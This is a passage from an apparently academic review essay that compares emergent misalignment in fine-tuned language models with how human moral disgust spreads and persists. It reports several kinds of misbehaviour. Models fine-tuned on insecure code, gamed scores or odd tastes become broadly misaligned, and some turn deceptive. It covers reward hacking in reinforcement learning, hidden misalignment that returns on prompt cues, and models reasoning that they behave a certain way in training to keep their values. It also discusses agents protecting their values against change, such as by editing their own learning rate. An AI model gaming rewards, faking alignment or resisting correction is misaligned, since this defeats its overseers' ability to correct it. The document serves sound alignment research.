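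Even in this first experiment, the effect depended on how the questions were phrased. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate rose from 20% to 65% when the researchers reworded the questions to suggest a coding task.

### Insecure code requested for teaching

For one of their two control datasets, Betley and colleagues kept the users' requests but gave secure code in reply. Models trained on it did not become broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning on programming was not enough to cause the problem.

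The other control kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for flawed code and gave a legitimate reason, such as preparing a class on computer security. Models trained on this version also gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions.

This is the most informative result in the experiment because the assistant's replies in the training data were the same in both versions. In the original version, the assistant harms a user who trusts it, while in the teaching version it helps a teacher. Betley and colleagues suggested that the teaching version is harmless because the reply can be explained without assuming bad intentions. If they are right, a model learns from its examples what sort of assistant would write such code, as well as how to write it.

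Later work weakens this conclusion without overturning it. Dubiński and colleagues trained seven copies of GPT-4.1 on the teaching version, then presented the standard questions as class material, with a note that the purpose was legitimate. The models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, but almost never did so when asked the same questions without this framing. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both cases. Asked about gender roles, one model answered that women belong in the kitchen, which a model that had learned only to help teachers would have no reason to say. But the rate was only 0.3% in GPT-4o, so the effect may depend heavily on the model.

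### Harmless tasks and odd tastes

Insecure code can do damage, so a model might treat it as an example of harming people. In the 2025 paper *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor and colleagues tested a milder kind of misconduct. They trained models on harmless tasks in which the assistant games the score, such as by repeating certain words in an essay because the grader counts them. This training also led to broader misalignment.

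In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) also trained GPT-4.1 on this data and confirmed the effect. A control set of very similar examples without gaming didn't produce it. The same pattern appeared, though weaker, in GPT-4.1-mini and in Qwen2.5-32B, a model with publicly available weights.

Gaming a score is still slightly dishonest. Tan and colleagues used a milder dataset, in which the assistant only has unpopular tastes. When asked what music it likes, it names out-of-tune recorder solos, and when asked about architecture, it praises Soviet-era housing blocks. Models trained on these replies also became somewhat misaligned, while models trained on popular tastes did not.

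This result is hard to explain as the spread of harmful behavior, since the examples contain nothing harmful. Tan and colleagues propose that the model still detects signs of ill will in them. Human writing may link perverse tastes with unpleasant characters, so this is possible, but the claim needs evidence beyond the effect it is meant to explain.

### A shared feature for a bad character

Some explanations are based on the network's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes text. Researchers treat each layer's list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in this space can correspond to a property such as hostility, just as directions corresponded to harmfulness and refusal in the study of mistaken refusals.

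In 2025, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found features whose activity had changed after fine-tuning on bad examples. Some seemed to represent a misaligned persona and could be used to steer the model's behavior. Soligo and colleagues extracted a "misalignment direction" from each of several misaligned models. The directions from models trained on different kinds of bad advice mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

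On this account, pretraining on human writing gives a model a general representation of bad characters, and training on insecure code strengthens it. This changes everything that depends on the representation, including answers about money, history and medicine. The teaching control fits this account well, since writing flawed code for a class doesn't make someone a bad person.

Fine-tuning may also simply damage a model's earlier safety training, as the full title of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) suggests. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on chemistry answers that people had posted online. The most downvoted answers produced more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but even the upvoted answers produced some, which lends this explanation some support. Damage alone can't easily explain the teaching control, however, because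 training on the same insecure code should do similar damage whatever reason the user gives for requesting it.

### Why a broad change can be easier than a narrow one

Soligo and colleagues argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) that training a model to write insecure code rarely affects only its code, though this is possible in principle, because broad misalignment is a more efficient and more stable solution.

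An example with invented numbers shows what efficiency means here. Suppose a training prompt has two features. The first has a value of 3 and marks any question put to the assistant. The second has a value of 1 and marks questions about code. The model's tendency to give a bad reply is the sum of each feature's value times its weight. Both weights start at zero, and training must raise the tendency to 1.

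The narrow solution puts a weight of 1 on the code feature and 0 on the other. A broad solution puts 0.1 on the code feature and 0.3 on the other, since 1 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1. Measured as the square root of the summed squares of the weights, the narrow change has a size of 1 and the broad change about 0.32. Ordinary training changes each weight in proportion to its feature, so it arrives at the broad solution. A question unrelated to code then gets a tendency of 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, almost as high as the 1 in training.

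In general, if *x* lists the features of the training prompt and *x′* those of some other prompt, the tendency on the other prompt is

$$\frac{x \cdot x'}{x \cdot x}$$

where *x* · *x′* means multiplying the matching features and adding up the results. The numerator is large when the two prompts have strong features in common. In a learner this simple, the claim that broad solutions are easier and the claim that behavior spreads by similarity are therefore two descriptions of the same calculation. Large networks are more complicated, so the two explanations could come apart there.

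Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by changing the learning schedule, which sets the size of each training step. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several schedules and searched for a run that learned the advice at least as well as another but behaved better elsewhere. The differences were small and shrank as they used more test questions. This supports Soligo's account, though a search over a few schedules with one model and one dataset could easily miss a narrow solution.

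### Generalization by similarity

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) argues that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization and that researchers can predict where it will appear. Its experiments cover 12 combinations of six models and four datasets (insecure code, and bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports).

Before any fine-tuning, they recorded each model's activations at the end of every training prompt and averaged them to get a central point, *c*. They did the same for 822 test prompts taken from real conversations with chatbots, choosing prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. The distance of a test prompt with activations *a* was

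$$d = 1 - \cos(a, c)$$

GPT-5.4 scored the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 to 100 for how harmful or evil they were. Prompts farther from the training data tended to get less harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance grew. For the original models it was only −0.07, so the fine-tuning must have produced the pattern.

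The figure of −0.73 probably makes individual answers look more predictable than they are. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, averaged them in groups of up to 20 and correlated the averages, which removes much of the noise. They also report the result from the best layer of each network, although many other layers showed the same trend. For the three advice datasets, but not for insecure code, the prompts closest to the training data also tended to be the most open-ended, and open-ended prompts leave more room for harmful answers.

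The experiments on format are harder to dismiss. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. The recorder enthusiast's answer, for example, became a Python function that returns the same sentence. Data written as advice, which looks more like the test questions, produced more misalignment than data written as code. Changing the format lowered the effect in every model and dataset they tested, by 52.5% on average. If only the harmful content mattered, the format should have made little difference.

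Format also affected the misalignment directions that Soligo and colleagues had found to be so alike. Li and colleagues compared the directions from models trained on different data:

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and odd tastes | 0.80 |
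| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and odd tastes as code | −0.12 |

The directions were similar when the data had a similar format and mostly differed when it didn't. Removing directions gave an even clearer result, which a single direction for bad character can't explain. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. The rate fell to 1.30% when the researchers removed that model's own misalignment direction, but rose to 15.28% when they instead removed the direction found in the model trained on insecure code.

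Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with ordinary models told to act evil. Across four models, distance from the insecure-code data predicted harmfulness well after fine-tuning (an average correlation of −0.75) but not after an evil instruction (−0.08). They conclude that emergent misalignment isn't a general evil persona. However, the second average combines very different results, including correlations of +0.69 for Gemma and −0.66 for Olmo. In Olmo, the evil instruction produced about the same pattern as fine-tuning. A persona created by training might also appear more readily in some conversations than in others, so these results are evidence only against an evil persona that appears uniformly across conversations.

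Similarity between prompts can predict where a change will appear, but not whether the change will be for the worse. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained control models on the same prompts with good replies instead of bad ones, and misalignment barely increased. Prompt similarity was the same in both cases, so the replies must determine what spreads. Something must also connect a fondness for recorder solos with harmful advice, possibly a shared representation of bad character.

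Distance from the training data also fails to explain some changes in behavior, so the rule that nearer prompts get worse answers is incomplete. Li and colleagues found that adding one or a few random tokens to the end of a question, which hardly changes its meaning, could change the harmfulness of the answers by more than 50 points. Distance didn't predict these changes, but a direction fitted to the models' harmfulness scores on other prompts predicted them moderately well, so they weren't random.

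All of this relies on an automated judge, GPT-5.4. On 200 answers that a person also scored, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.60, so they shared only about 36% of their variance. Li and colleagues consider the judge reliable because it agreed about as well with two other language models. That agreement is less reassuring because the models may share biases. The judge is probably good enough to detect a trend over hundreds of prompts, but less trustworthy about any single answer.

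### How uneven the effect is

Some questions bring out far more misalignment than others. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's average harmlessness score ranged from 73 to 99 out of 100, depending on the question. The activations that each question produced before the narrow fine-tuning accounted for 20% to 50% of this variation. This agrees with Li's claim that the effect is partly predictable, but at least half the variation comes from other causes, such as the particular training data.

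Models differ even more than questions do. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets each and measured eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, with 3,202 test items. They left out items from the area that a model had been trained on, so a model trained on bad medical advice got no credit for giving more of it. For each kind of misconduct, they measured

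$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

where *r* is the share of answers that show it. A rise from 60% to 80% gives 0.5, because it uses up half of the remaining room. The averages ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relationship to size.

Both extremes are hard to interpret. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method left much of it untouched. Each model had only one training run per dataset, so nobody can tell from these figures how much a second run would differ.

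The original eight questions measured the overall amount of misalignment fairly well but did poorly at identifying its kind. On average across the models, training on insecure code produced a rate of 0.00 on those questions, although discrimination rose by 0.18 on Domingues's scale. Training on bad mathematics data also produced a rate of 0.00, while deception rose by 0.31. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 in at least one kind of misconduct. A researcher who used only the original test could therefore conclude that a model was unaffected when it had become more deceptive.

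Small, accidental differences in training data can also mislead researchers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a handful of good examples seemed at first to reverse misalignment the researchers had trained into models, but traces most of this quick recovery to a difference in reply length. The researchers could still produce emergent misalignment, but the paper describes it as much more brittle than earlier papers imply.

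### Inoculation prompting as a test

Researchers can test these explanations by changing what a model is likely to learn from the same bad replies. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behavior, then leave it out when they use the model.

Tan and colleagues first tried the method on harmless habits. They trained GPT-4.1 on math problems with answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples included no instruction about this, the model learned both habits. When each example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English, often in capitals, after the instruction was removed.

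Researchers added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples of insecure code, gamed scores and odd tastes. In all three cases, the model became much less misaligned than when it was trained without the sentence, though it kept the narrow habit it was trained on, such as writing insecure code.

Their explanation is that the instruction makes the bad replies less surprising. In fine-tuning, the push on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. If a model gives the next token of some insecure code a probability of 0.01, the push is 0.99. If an instruction raises that probability to 0.9, the push is only 0.1, so the model has much less to learn about how it should behave in general. Similarly, in conditioning, once one cue predicts the outcome, almost nothing is learned about other cues.

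The wording of the instruction matters, as it should if this explanation is right. An instruction saying that the assistant's code often contains a subtle error worked as an inoculation against training on insecure code. A very similar instruction saying only that users often ask for code did not work, and a meaningless string of characters had no effect. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues taught a small model that a character called Alice speaks German. "You are Alice" then worked as an inoculation when they trained the model on German replies, but it did not work in a model that had never learned about Alice. A similar association between Alice and capital letters had a weaker effect, so the method isn't fully reliable even in simple cases.

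Wichers and colleagues, in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that the instructions that bring out the unwanted behavior most strongly before training tend to protect best. Developers can therefore choose an instruction without training a model with each candidate. However, *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions meant to prevent emergent misalignment often fail to bring out the behavior at all, perhaps because the model refuses harmful requests. Both findings can be true if an instruction can make a bad reply a thousand times more likely while leaving it too rare to show up in a test.

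Inoculation also tends to leave misalignment that stays hidden until a cue in the prompt triggers it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the evil instruction, then gave it harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI." Its misalignment returned, although the same instructions did not misalign the original model. In another experiment, they trained models on facts that match Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Telling the trained models never to adopt unexpected characters made some of them identify as Hitler. The models had apparently associated the behavior with the instruction's topic or wording instead of its meaning.

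These results fit the bad-character explanation, because when an instruction already supplies the bad character, the model has less need to acquire one. They also fit the idea that training finds the easiest change, since the instruction gives the model another feature to attach the change to. They are harder to explain by prompt similarity alone, because every added instruction makes the training prompts less like ordinary questions, but only some instructions help. Perhaps the instructions that help move the model's activations much farther than the others do, which researchers could check by measuring the distances. That would agree with Zhao and colleagues, who found that habits taught under unusual system prompts stay narrower.

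### Which explanation resembles the spread of disgust

The similarity account best fits the experiments on contact and resemblance. People avoided fudge because of its shape although they knew what it was made of, and models changed their behavior less when the same bad content came in a different format. In both cases, the response depended on features that should have been irrelevant. But if responses spread by similarity, they should weaken as things become less alike, and betrayal is very different from rot. Unless the two have important concepts in common, this account gives little reason to expect strong disgust at betrayal.

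A shared representation of bad character would connect the narrow training to conduct in unrelated areas. Giner-Sorolla and Chapman similarly think that moral disgust responds more to a person's character than to the harm done. The comparison is less convincing in light of the teaching control, where changing the apparent intention behind the code removed most of the effect. Human disgust doesn't seem to depend on intention in this way, since people found incest about equally disgusting whether or not the couple knew they were related. In this respect, emergent misalignment looks more like moral judgment than disgust.

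Soligo's account resembles Millidge's argument that a brain saves effort by using the same concepts for its own pain and another person's. Byrnes replied that experience would soon correct this kind of generalization. An experiment by Dubiński and colleagues gives both of them some support. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful replies, which show the model that it should behave well elsewhere. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 25% when it was asked to answer in the form of a Python string. The helpful replies corrected the model's behavior in conversations like those replies but left it misaligned in settings that resembled the insecure code.

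None of these experiments includes a close counterpart to the feeling of disgust. Most use supervised fine-tuning, where the examples give the exact words to produce and no judge or reward model scores the result. They are therefore evidence about downstream generalization but can't show whether a reward would also extend.

Some evidence comes from reinforcement learning. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that had learned to cheat for reward in the company's own training setup became misaligned more broadly. Dubiński and colleagues report that inoculation reduced the misalignment in that setup by 75% to 90%, and they attribute part of this reduction to the models learning from their own replies. They ran tests that only imitate this feature of reinforcement learning, using wrong answers to trivia questions. Misalignment under the original instruction was 21.6%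 when GPT-4.1 was trained on another model's wrong answers and 11.6% when it was trained on its own.

Even in Anthropic's case, the reward covered only the training tasks, and the wider misconduct appeared in tests that did not reward it. An experiment closer to moral disgust would train a reward model on judgments about insecure code alone, then check whether its scores for bad medical advice also changed. If they did, the reward signal itself would have spread beyond code.

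## Why an attached signal persists and what removes it

Entrenchment is the persistence of a learned response after its original cause has gone or despite evidence against it. It can happen for at least four reasons: the learner may avoid experiences that would correct the response, the signal may keep arriving, new learners may copy the response from old ones, or an agent may protect it on purpose.

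### Avoidance prevents correction

Suppose a learner values an act at −0.5 when the act's true value is 0.2, and the alternative is worth 0. A diner who was once ill after eating oysters might face this choice whenever the menu offers oysters or soup. A learner that always takes the option with the higher estimate will choose the soup. Because it never tries the oysters, its estimate stays at −0.5 and it misses out on 0.2 with every choice.

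If something makes the learner try the act, the mistake doesn't last long. With a learning rate of 0.1, each trial removes a tenth of the remaining error, so the estimate after *n* trials is

$$V_n = 0.2 - 0.7 \times 0.9^n$$

The learner's estimate of the act's value is about −0.02 after 11 trials and just above zero after 12, when the learner begins to prefer the act. A learner that tries the act at random in 5% of its choices needs about 12/0.05 = 240 choices to reach 12 trials.

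The learner corrects mistakes in the other direction much sooner. If the estimate is 0.5 and the true value is −0.2, the learner chooses the act 12 times in a row and then gives it up. The learner therefore tends to lose mistaken attractions and keep mistaken aversions, even though it learns equally fast from good and bad results.

Language models can have the same problem during reinforcement learning, which scores only the answers the model writes. If a model has come to offer polite criticism in only one answer in 10,000, it will need to write about 120,000 answers to get 12 trials. Developers can get around this by fine-tuning the model on polite criticism that somebody else wrote, so that it learns from good examples it would almost never have produced.

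### Extinction of disgust and fear

Psychologists can also expose people to what they avoid through an extinction procedure, in which a person repeatedly encounters a cue without the unpleasant event that used to follow it. This works well for fear, but disgust tends to decline more slowly.

Bosman, Borg and de Jong (2016), in *Optimising Extinction of Conditioned Disgust*, tested a possible reason with 133 psychology students, all women. The students saw pictures of pea soup and a sausage roll. One food always came before a film of a woman vomiting, and the other before a film of glassblowing. The researchers then asked one group to take a bite of each food. A second group watched an actress eat the foods, a third watched her use her phone beside them without touching them, and the rest did none of these. All the students then saw the pictures many times without the films. Direct contact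 with the food that had come before the vomiting film produced a relatively strong rise in willingness to eat it, which was still evident a week later.

Bosman and colleagues attribute this to the kind of threat involved. Someone who expects an electric shock can tell at once that it hasn't come, but nobody can tell by looking at soup whether it contains pathogens. In the calculation above, looking at the soup would not count as a trial. People can therefore face a disgusting thing repeatedly while avoiding the experience that would correct them.

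*Trauma reminders and disgust* describes another possible reason. In evaluative conditioning, a person comes to dislike something because it occurred together with something unpleasant, without predicting that the bad event will happen again. Someone who dislikes the soup for this reason doesn't expect to see vomiting, so they learn nothing when it doesn't happen. Pairing the soup with something pleasant, known as counter-conditioning, might work better, but *Acquisition and maintenance of disgust reactions in an OCD analogue sample* found that it only partly removed a newly learned disgust.

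Direct comparisons mostly suggest that disgust lasts longer than fear. In *Is Disgust More Resistant to Extinction Than Fear?*, Mitchell, Coifman and Olatunji (2024) combined 14 laboratory results on each emotion and concluded that disgust is more resistant. Their conference abstract doesn't give the size of the difference.

Individual experiments give less clear results. In *Is Acquired Disgust More Difficult to Extinguish Than Acquired Fear?*, Zeng, Lv and Zheng (2021) showed 28 students geometric shapes followed by disgusting, frightening or neutral pictures. They then showed each shape 90 times without the disgusting or frightening pictures, compared with eight to ten times in most studies. Fear ratings no longer differed between the shapes, but disgust ratings still did. However, the students rated the shape previously paired with frightening pictures about as disgusting as the one paired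 with disgusting pictures, so the result is not specific to learned disgust.

A late electrical response in the students' brains seemed to suggest the opposite. The response to the fear shape still differed from the response to the neutral one, but the response to the disgust shape no longer did. Zeng and colleagues take this to mean that fear was harder to extinguish in the brain. This inference is weak because the responses to the fear and disgust shapes did not differ reliably from each other.

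*Differences in conditioning using unconditioned stimuli evoking fear, disgust or both emotions* spread the procedure over three days. People who had seen frightening pictures came closest to no longer expecting them, but disgust ratings fell most among people who had seen disgusting pictures. The disgust group started with higher disgust ratings than the fear group, so its ratings had further to fall.

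Learned disgust probably fades more slowly than learned fear, at least when people only look at the cue. These experiments used food, faces and shapes, and none tested disgust at a betrayal. If moral disgust uses the pathogen signal, it might be even harder to extinguish, because a betrayal has no equivalent of eating a food and not getting sick.

### A signal whose source nobody corrects

Trying the act helps only if the resulting reward is accurate. A fixed reward model can keep giving a policy the same wrong score, and Byrnes thinks a learned predictor that supplies reward can do the same to a person.

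In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes connects this to what the writer Scott Alexander calls a trapped prior. If just the idea of a spider causes strong arousal, the brain has no separate signal that a harmless garden spider doesn't warrant it. The person may meet thousands of garden spiders and remain just as afraid. Byrnes thinks correcting the reaction might take carefully designed exposure therapy.

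Developers can sometimes remove the source of the signal. After OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to the reward for the Nerdy personality, it removed that reward from training. This prevents further reinforcement but doesn't change a model that has already learned the habit. OpenAI had also retired the personality in mid-March 2026, and it attributes a drop in GPT-5.4 Thinking's goblin mentions to this. But withdrawing the personality's prompt doesn't alter the model's weights, so the same model would presumably have kept mentioning goblins if someone had given it that prompt.

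### Moral verdicts that outlast their reasons

If a feeling produces a moral judgment, refuting the person's stated reasons should not change the judgment. Haidt and two coworkers reported this effect, called moral dumbfounding, in which a person keeps a moral judgment despite being unable to give a reason for it.

*The causal cognition of wrong doing* describes Haidt's study, in which students at the University of Virginia judged stories about sibling incest and cannibalism. The experimenter also invited them to drink juice that had touched a sterilized cockroach and to sign away their souls. Gray and colleagues recount that the experimenter rejected every reason students gave for condemning the incest. If a student worried about deformed children, the experimenter pointed out that the siblings had used contraception. Eventually the students ran out of reasons, and Haidt concluded that reasoning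 may never have been behind their condemnation.

According to McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, the evidence for dumbfounding consisted for almost two decades of this one study, which had 30 participants and never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Royzman and coworkers then offered participants a list of possible reasons based on harm or social norms, and many endorsed them. When the researchers excluded these people, dumbfounding practically disappeared.

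McHugh and coworkers replied that endorsing a reason on a list doesn't mean a person based their judgment on it. They estimated that Royzman's method wrongly excluded about half of the dumbfounded participants, compared with under 10% for their own stricter test. They still found some dumbfounding with their test, though less than early reports had suggested.

In 2023, researchers looked for moral dumbfounding outside Western countries. Participants rated an act, read three counterarguments, and then had to say how the act could be wrong. The researchers counted participants as dumbfounded only if they chose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason."

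| Act | China (42 people) | India (181 people) | Mainly the Middle East and North Africa (253 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing a drug to save one's wife | 19% | 11% | 12% |
| Pushing one person off a bridge to save five | 21% | 26% | 19% |
| Consensual incest between siblings | 17% | 18% | Not asked |
| Eating meat from a corpse | 31% | 24% | Not asked |
| Breaking a promise to a dying mother | Not asked | Not asked | 9% |
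| Eating the family's dead dog | Not asked | Not asked | 16% |

In the Chinese and Indian groups, average ratings of the acts hardly changed after the counterarguments. This supports the idea that moral verdicts can outlast the reasons given for them, but disgust doesn't seem to be necessary for this. Pushing someone off a bridge, which doesn't suggest infection, dumbfounded more people than incest did in both groups.

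McHugh and colleagues think that people learn to classify acts as wrong through repetition, and that the classification becomes automatic whether or not they discuss the reasons. People rarely discuss taboos. In January 2016, for instance, a Scottish parliamentary committee took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalize incest between consenting adults. On this view, a verdict can persist as a habit without a continuing signal of disgust.

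The participants may also have been less unreasonable than the word "dumbfounded" suggests. Gray and colleagues note doubts about whether people accept that the incest in the story is harmless. Someone who suspects it will damage the siblings' relationship has a reason to condemn it, even if they can't state that reason in an interview.

### Habits that enter the next model's training data

Retiring the Nerdy personality did not stop OpenAI's models from mentioning goblins. GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the cause, and its fine-tuning data included the creatures. It mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had.

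Copying alone doesn't guarantee that a habit will last. Let *g* be the small share of a model's answers that mention goblins, and let *f* be the share of the next model's fine-tuning data that comes from those answers. Suppose that answers with goblins are *k* times as likely as others to end up in the data, and that the rest of the data has none. If the next model mentions goblins as often as its data do, then approximately

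$$g_{\text{next}} = f\,k\,g$$

With *f* at 0.5 and no preference for goblins (*k* = 1), the habit halves with each new model. At *k* = 2 it stays constant, and at *k* = 3 it grows by half each time. These numbers are invented, but they show that a habit diluted by other data persists only if something favors it. People who select training examples for their charm could favor goblins without noticing.

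OpenAI responded by filtering out training examples that contained creature words, which pushes *k* toward zero. A crude filter can also remove harmless material, and the company found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Because GPT-5.5 already had the habit, OpenAI also gave it an instruction in Codex to suppress goblins. The company published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the creatures back, which suggests that the instruction did not erase the habit.

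Disgust can similarly help social rules survive. In *On the Genealogy of Norms* (2002), the philosopher Shaun Nichols compared a sixteenth-century manual of manners by Erasmus with modern etiquette and found that rules against disgusting acts were more likely to have survived than other rules. He argues that a rule is more likely to be passed on if it prohibits something people already find upsetting. In the formula, disgust would raise *k*. However, rules about spitting and nose-blowing may also have survived because they limit infection.

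The goblin habit itself passed from one model to the next, whereas Nichols's theory assumes that each new generation already feels disgust and copies the rule. His findings help explain why a rule backed by disgust lasts, but not how disgust could become attached to betrayal.

### Agents that protect their present values

A person can also avoid a correction deliberately, as Byrnes does when he avoids cigarettes for fear of addiction. He calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration", meaning that an agent avoids certain situations because they would change what it wants. The oyster-avoider wrongly expects a bad experience, whereas Byrnes avoids smoking because he expects it to feel rewarding, and he may be right.

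People sometimes change the reward itself. *Reward Function Design* gives the examples of an alcoholic who takes disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and an opioid addict who takes naltrexone, which blocks the opioid's effects. An AI system might have more direct methods, such as altering the code that sets its own learning rate.

An agent with plans for the distant future has a general reason to keep its current values. Byrnes imagines a man in the middle of a long project to prevent nuclear war. Someone offers him a meditation workshop that would leave him content with the world as it is. He refuses, because the project would be less likely to succeed if he stopped caring about it. In some experiments, language models have written in their reasoning that they were behaving a certain way during training to keep their current values.

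Moral disgust could protect itself in the same way. A civil servant who is disgusted by bribery might turn down a post in a corrupt department, knowing that people there get used to taking bribes. Most observers would approve, but whether such entrenchment is welcome depends on the value it protects. A developer would be glad if a system protected its honesty but not if it protected a habit of deceiving its users.

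Byrnes considers such self-protection a strong default for advanced AI but not a certainty. People often welcome changes in their desires as they grow older and call the result wisdom, though he admits they may be rationalizing something they can't prevent.

### Retraining misaligned models

Disgust may be slow to fade, but developers have removed some kinds of trained misconduct quickly. The clearest tests are on emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers took a GPT-4o model that had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 small training steps, or roughly 120 examples, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, and that figure came from a single ambiguous answer.

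Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5%, even though the advice had nothing to do with code. This makes sense if the original training mostly changed something common to all conversations. In the earlier example with invented numbers, training on bad code put a weight of 0.3 on the feature that marks any question and 0.1 on the feature that marks code. Training on good health answers would reduce the first weight to zero but leave the second unchanged. The model would then behave well in general but keep a slight tendency to write bad code.

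Similarly, in the experiment, the model retrained on secure code ended up less likely to write insecure code than the model retrained on health advice. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misconduct declined, but some were still above their original levels after 180 steps. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* explicitly limits its conclusion to this type of misalignment.

Later work found that a model can pass the standard tests and still misbehave on other prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on as many as 10,000 helpful, harmless replies. Misaligned answers to the standard questions almost disappeared. But when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that request. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

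A rate of 0.41% is low and would have been easy to miss, but it is surprising after 80 times as many corrective examples as in the experiment with secure code. The new training probably seldom reached the setting where the old behavior remained, as in their experiment that mixed helpful replies with insecure code. This resembles the avoidance problem, except that the choice of training data, rather than the learner's own choices, kept the learner from the corrective experience. Dubiński and colleagues also point to a model at Anthropic that had learned to cheat for reward. After further training with human feedback, it remained misaligned only in certain contexts.

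*An Emergent Mirage* found that some quick recoveries are due in large part to reply length. The researchers repeatedly misaligned and realigned Qwen2.5-14B using 6,000 finance questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. At first, 40 safe answers seemed to be enough to realign the model. It then stayed aligned when trained on risky advice again, as though the safe answers had made it immune.

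However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched their lengths, they could misalign the realigned model again. The study tested only one model. The secure-code experiment used different data, so its result may not have the same weakness. Even so, a quick recovery is hard to interpret unless the good and bad examples differ only in content.

Misalignment can also fade when a model trains on the same examples that caused it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used distillation, in which a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to each possible next token. Distilling from a well-behaved teacher on 800 of the unsafe examples that had misaligned the student reduced its misalignment to nearly zero. The teacher can give a low probability to the next word of some dangerous advice, and the student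 then learns that low probability instead of treating the word as correct. The effect of bad outputs in a training set therefore depends on the signal that training attaches to them.

These results are evidence against a general claim that trained responses are as hard to remove as disgust. Developers can often remove most of a fault with little training if they know about it and can produce examples that correct it. They can also return to an earlier copy of the weights, which is impossible with a person. But the goblins persisted for months because nobody had traced their cause, and the misalignment behind the Python prompt would have persisted because the standard tests didn't look for it.

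### When to stop updating values

Byrnes argues that letting a system keep learning, so that experience can correct its mistakes, has its own danger. He is writing about a future kind of AI that would learn throughout its life, as a brain does. One process would learn facts, such as the capital of Uganda, and another would update desires, for example by making the system want to repeat an activity it found rewarding. The second process would bring the system's desires closer and closer to its reward function, including any errors it contains.

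The oyster example can be extended to show the problem. Suppose the learner also has an aversion to cheating, which it values at −0.5. Its developers would like it to keep this aversion, but a flaw in the reward function pays 1 for cheating. After *n* trials of each act, the two estimates are

$$V_{\text{harmless}} = 0.2 - 0.7 \times 0.9^n, \qquad V_{\text{cheating}} = 1 - 1.5 \times 0.9^n$$

The developers can't get the values they want just by choosing when to stop the updates, because the learner begins to prefer cheating to doing nothing after four trials but needs 12 to accept the harmless act. If they stop after three trials of each act, it will still avoid both. Stopping after four to 11 trials gives the worst result, a learner that cheats but still avoids the harmless act. If they never stop, it will do both.

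Byrnes calls too little updating of desires "under-sculpting", which leaves old mistakes in place, and too much "over-sculpting", which leads to specification gaming. He suggests that goal misgeneralization, such as an agent running past the coin in CoinRun, can be seen as a failure to update desires when they needed it.

Early stopping is a standard machine learning technique that ends training before a network starts to fit the noise in its data. It relies on the network learning the right pattern first. Byrnes doubts that networks learn the right values first. Because people show annoyance only when they notice they have been misled, a system might learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", and stopping early would then preserve the wrong lesson.

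Stopping also makes the outcome harder to predict, because a system's final desires could depend on which ones it acquired first and even on random differences between training runs. Byrnes considers this a minor problem compared with what happens when the world changes. Developers want AI systems to value things like "human flourishing", which are loose bundles of associations. New technology may create situations where some of those associations make an action seem good and others make it seem bad. A person can keep thinking about such a situation and see how it feels, which amounts to consulting their innate signals again, but a system with frozen desires may have nothing comparable to consult.

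Developers could instead block only some updates, as Byrnes thinks the brain does for compassion. In the example, they could block updates about cheating and let the learner continue with the harmless act. But they would have to know in advance which of a system's aversions are mistakes.

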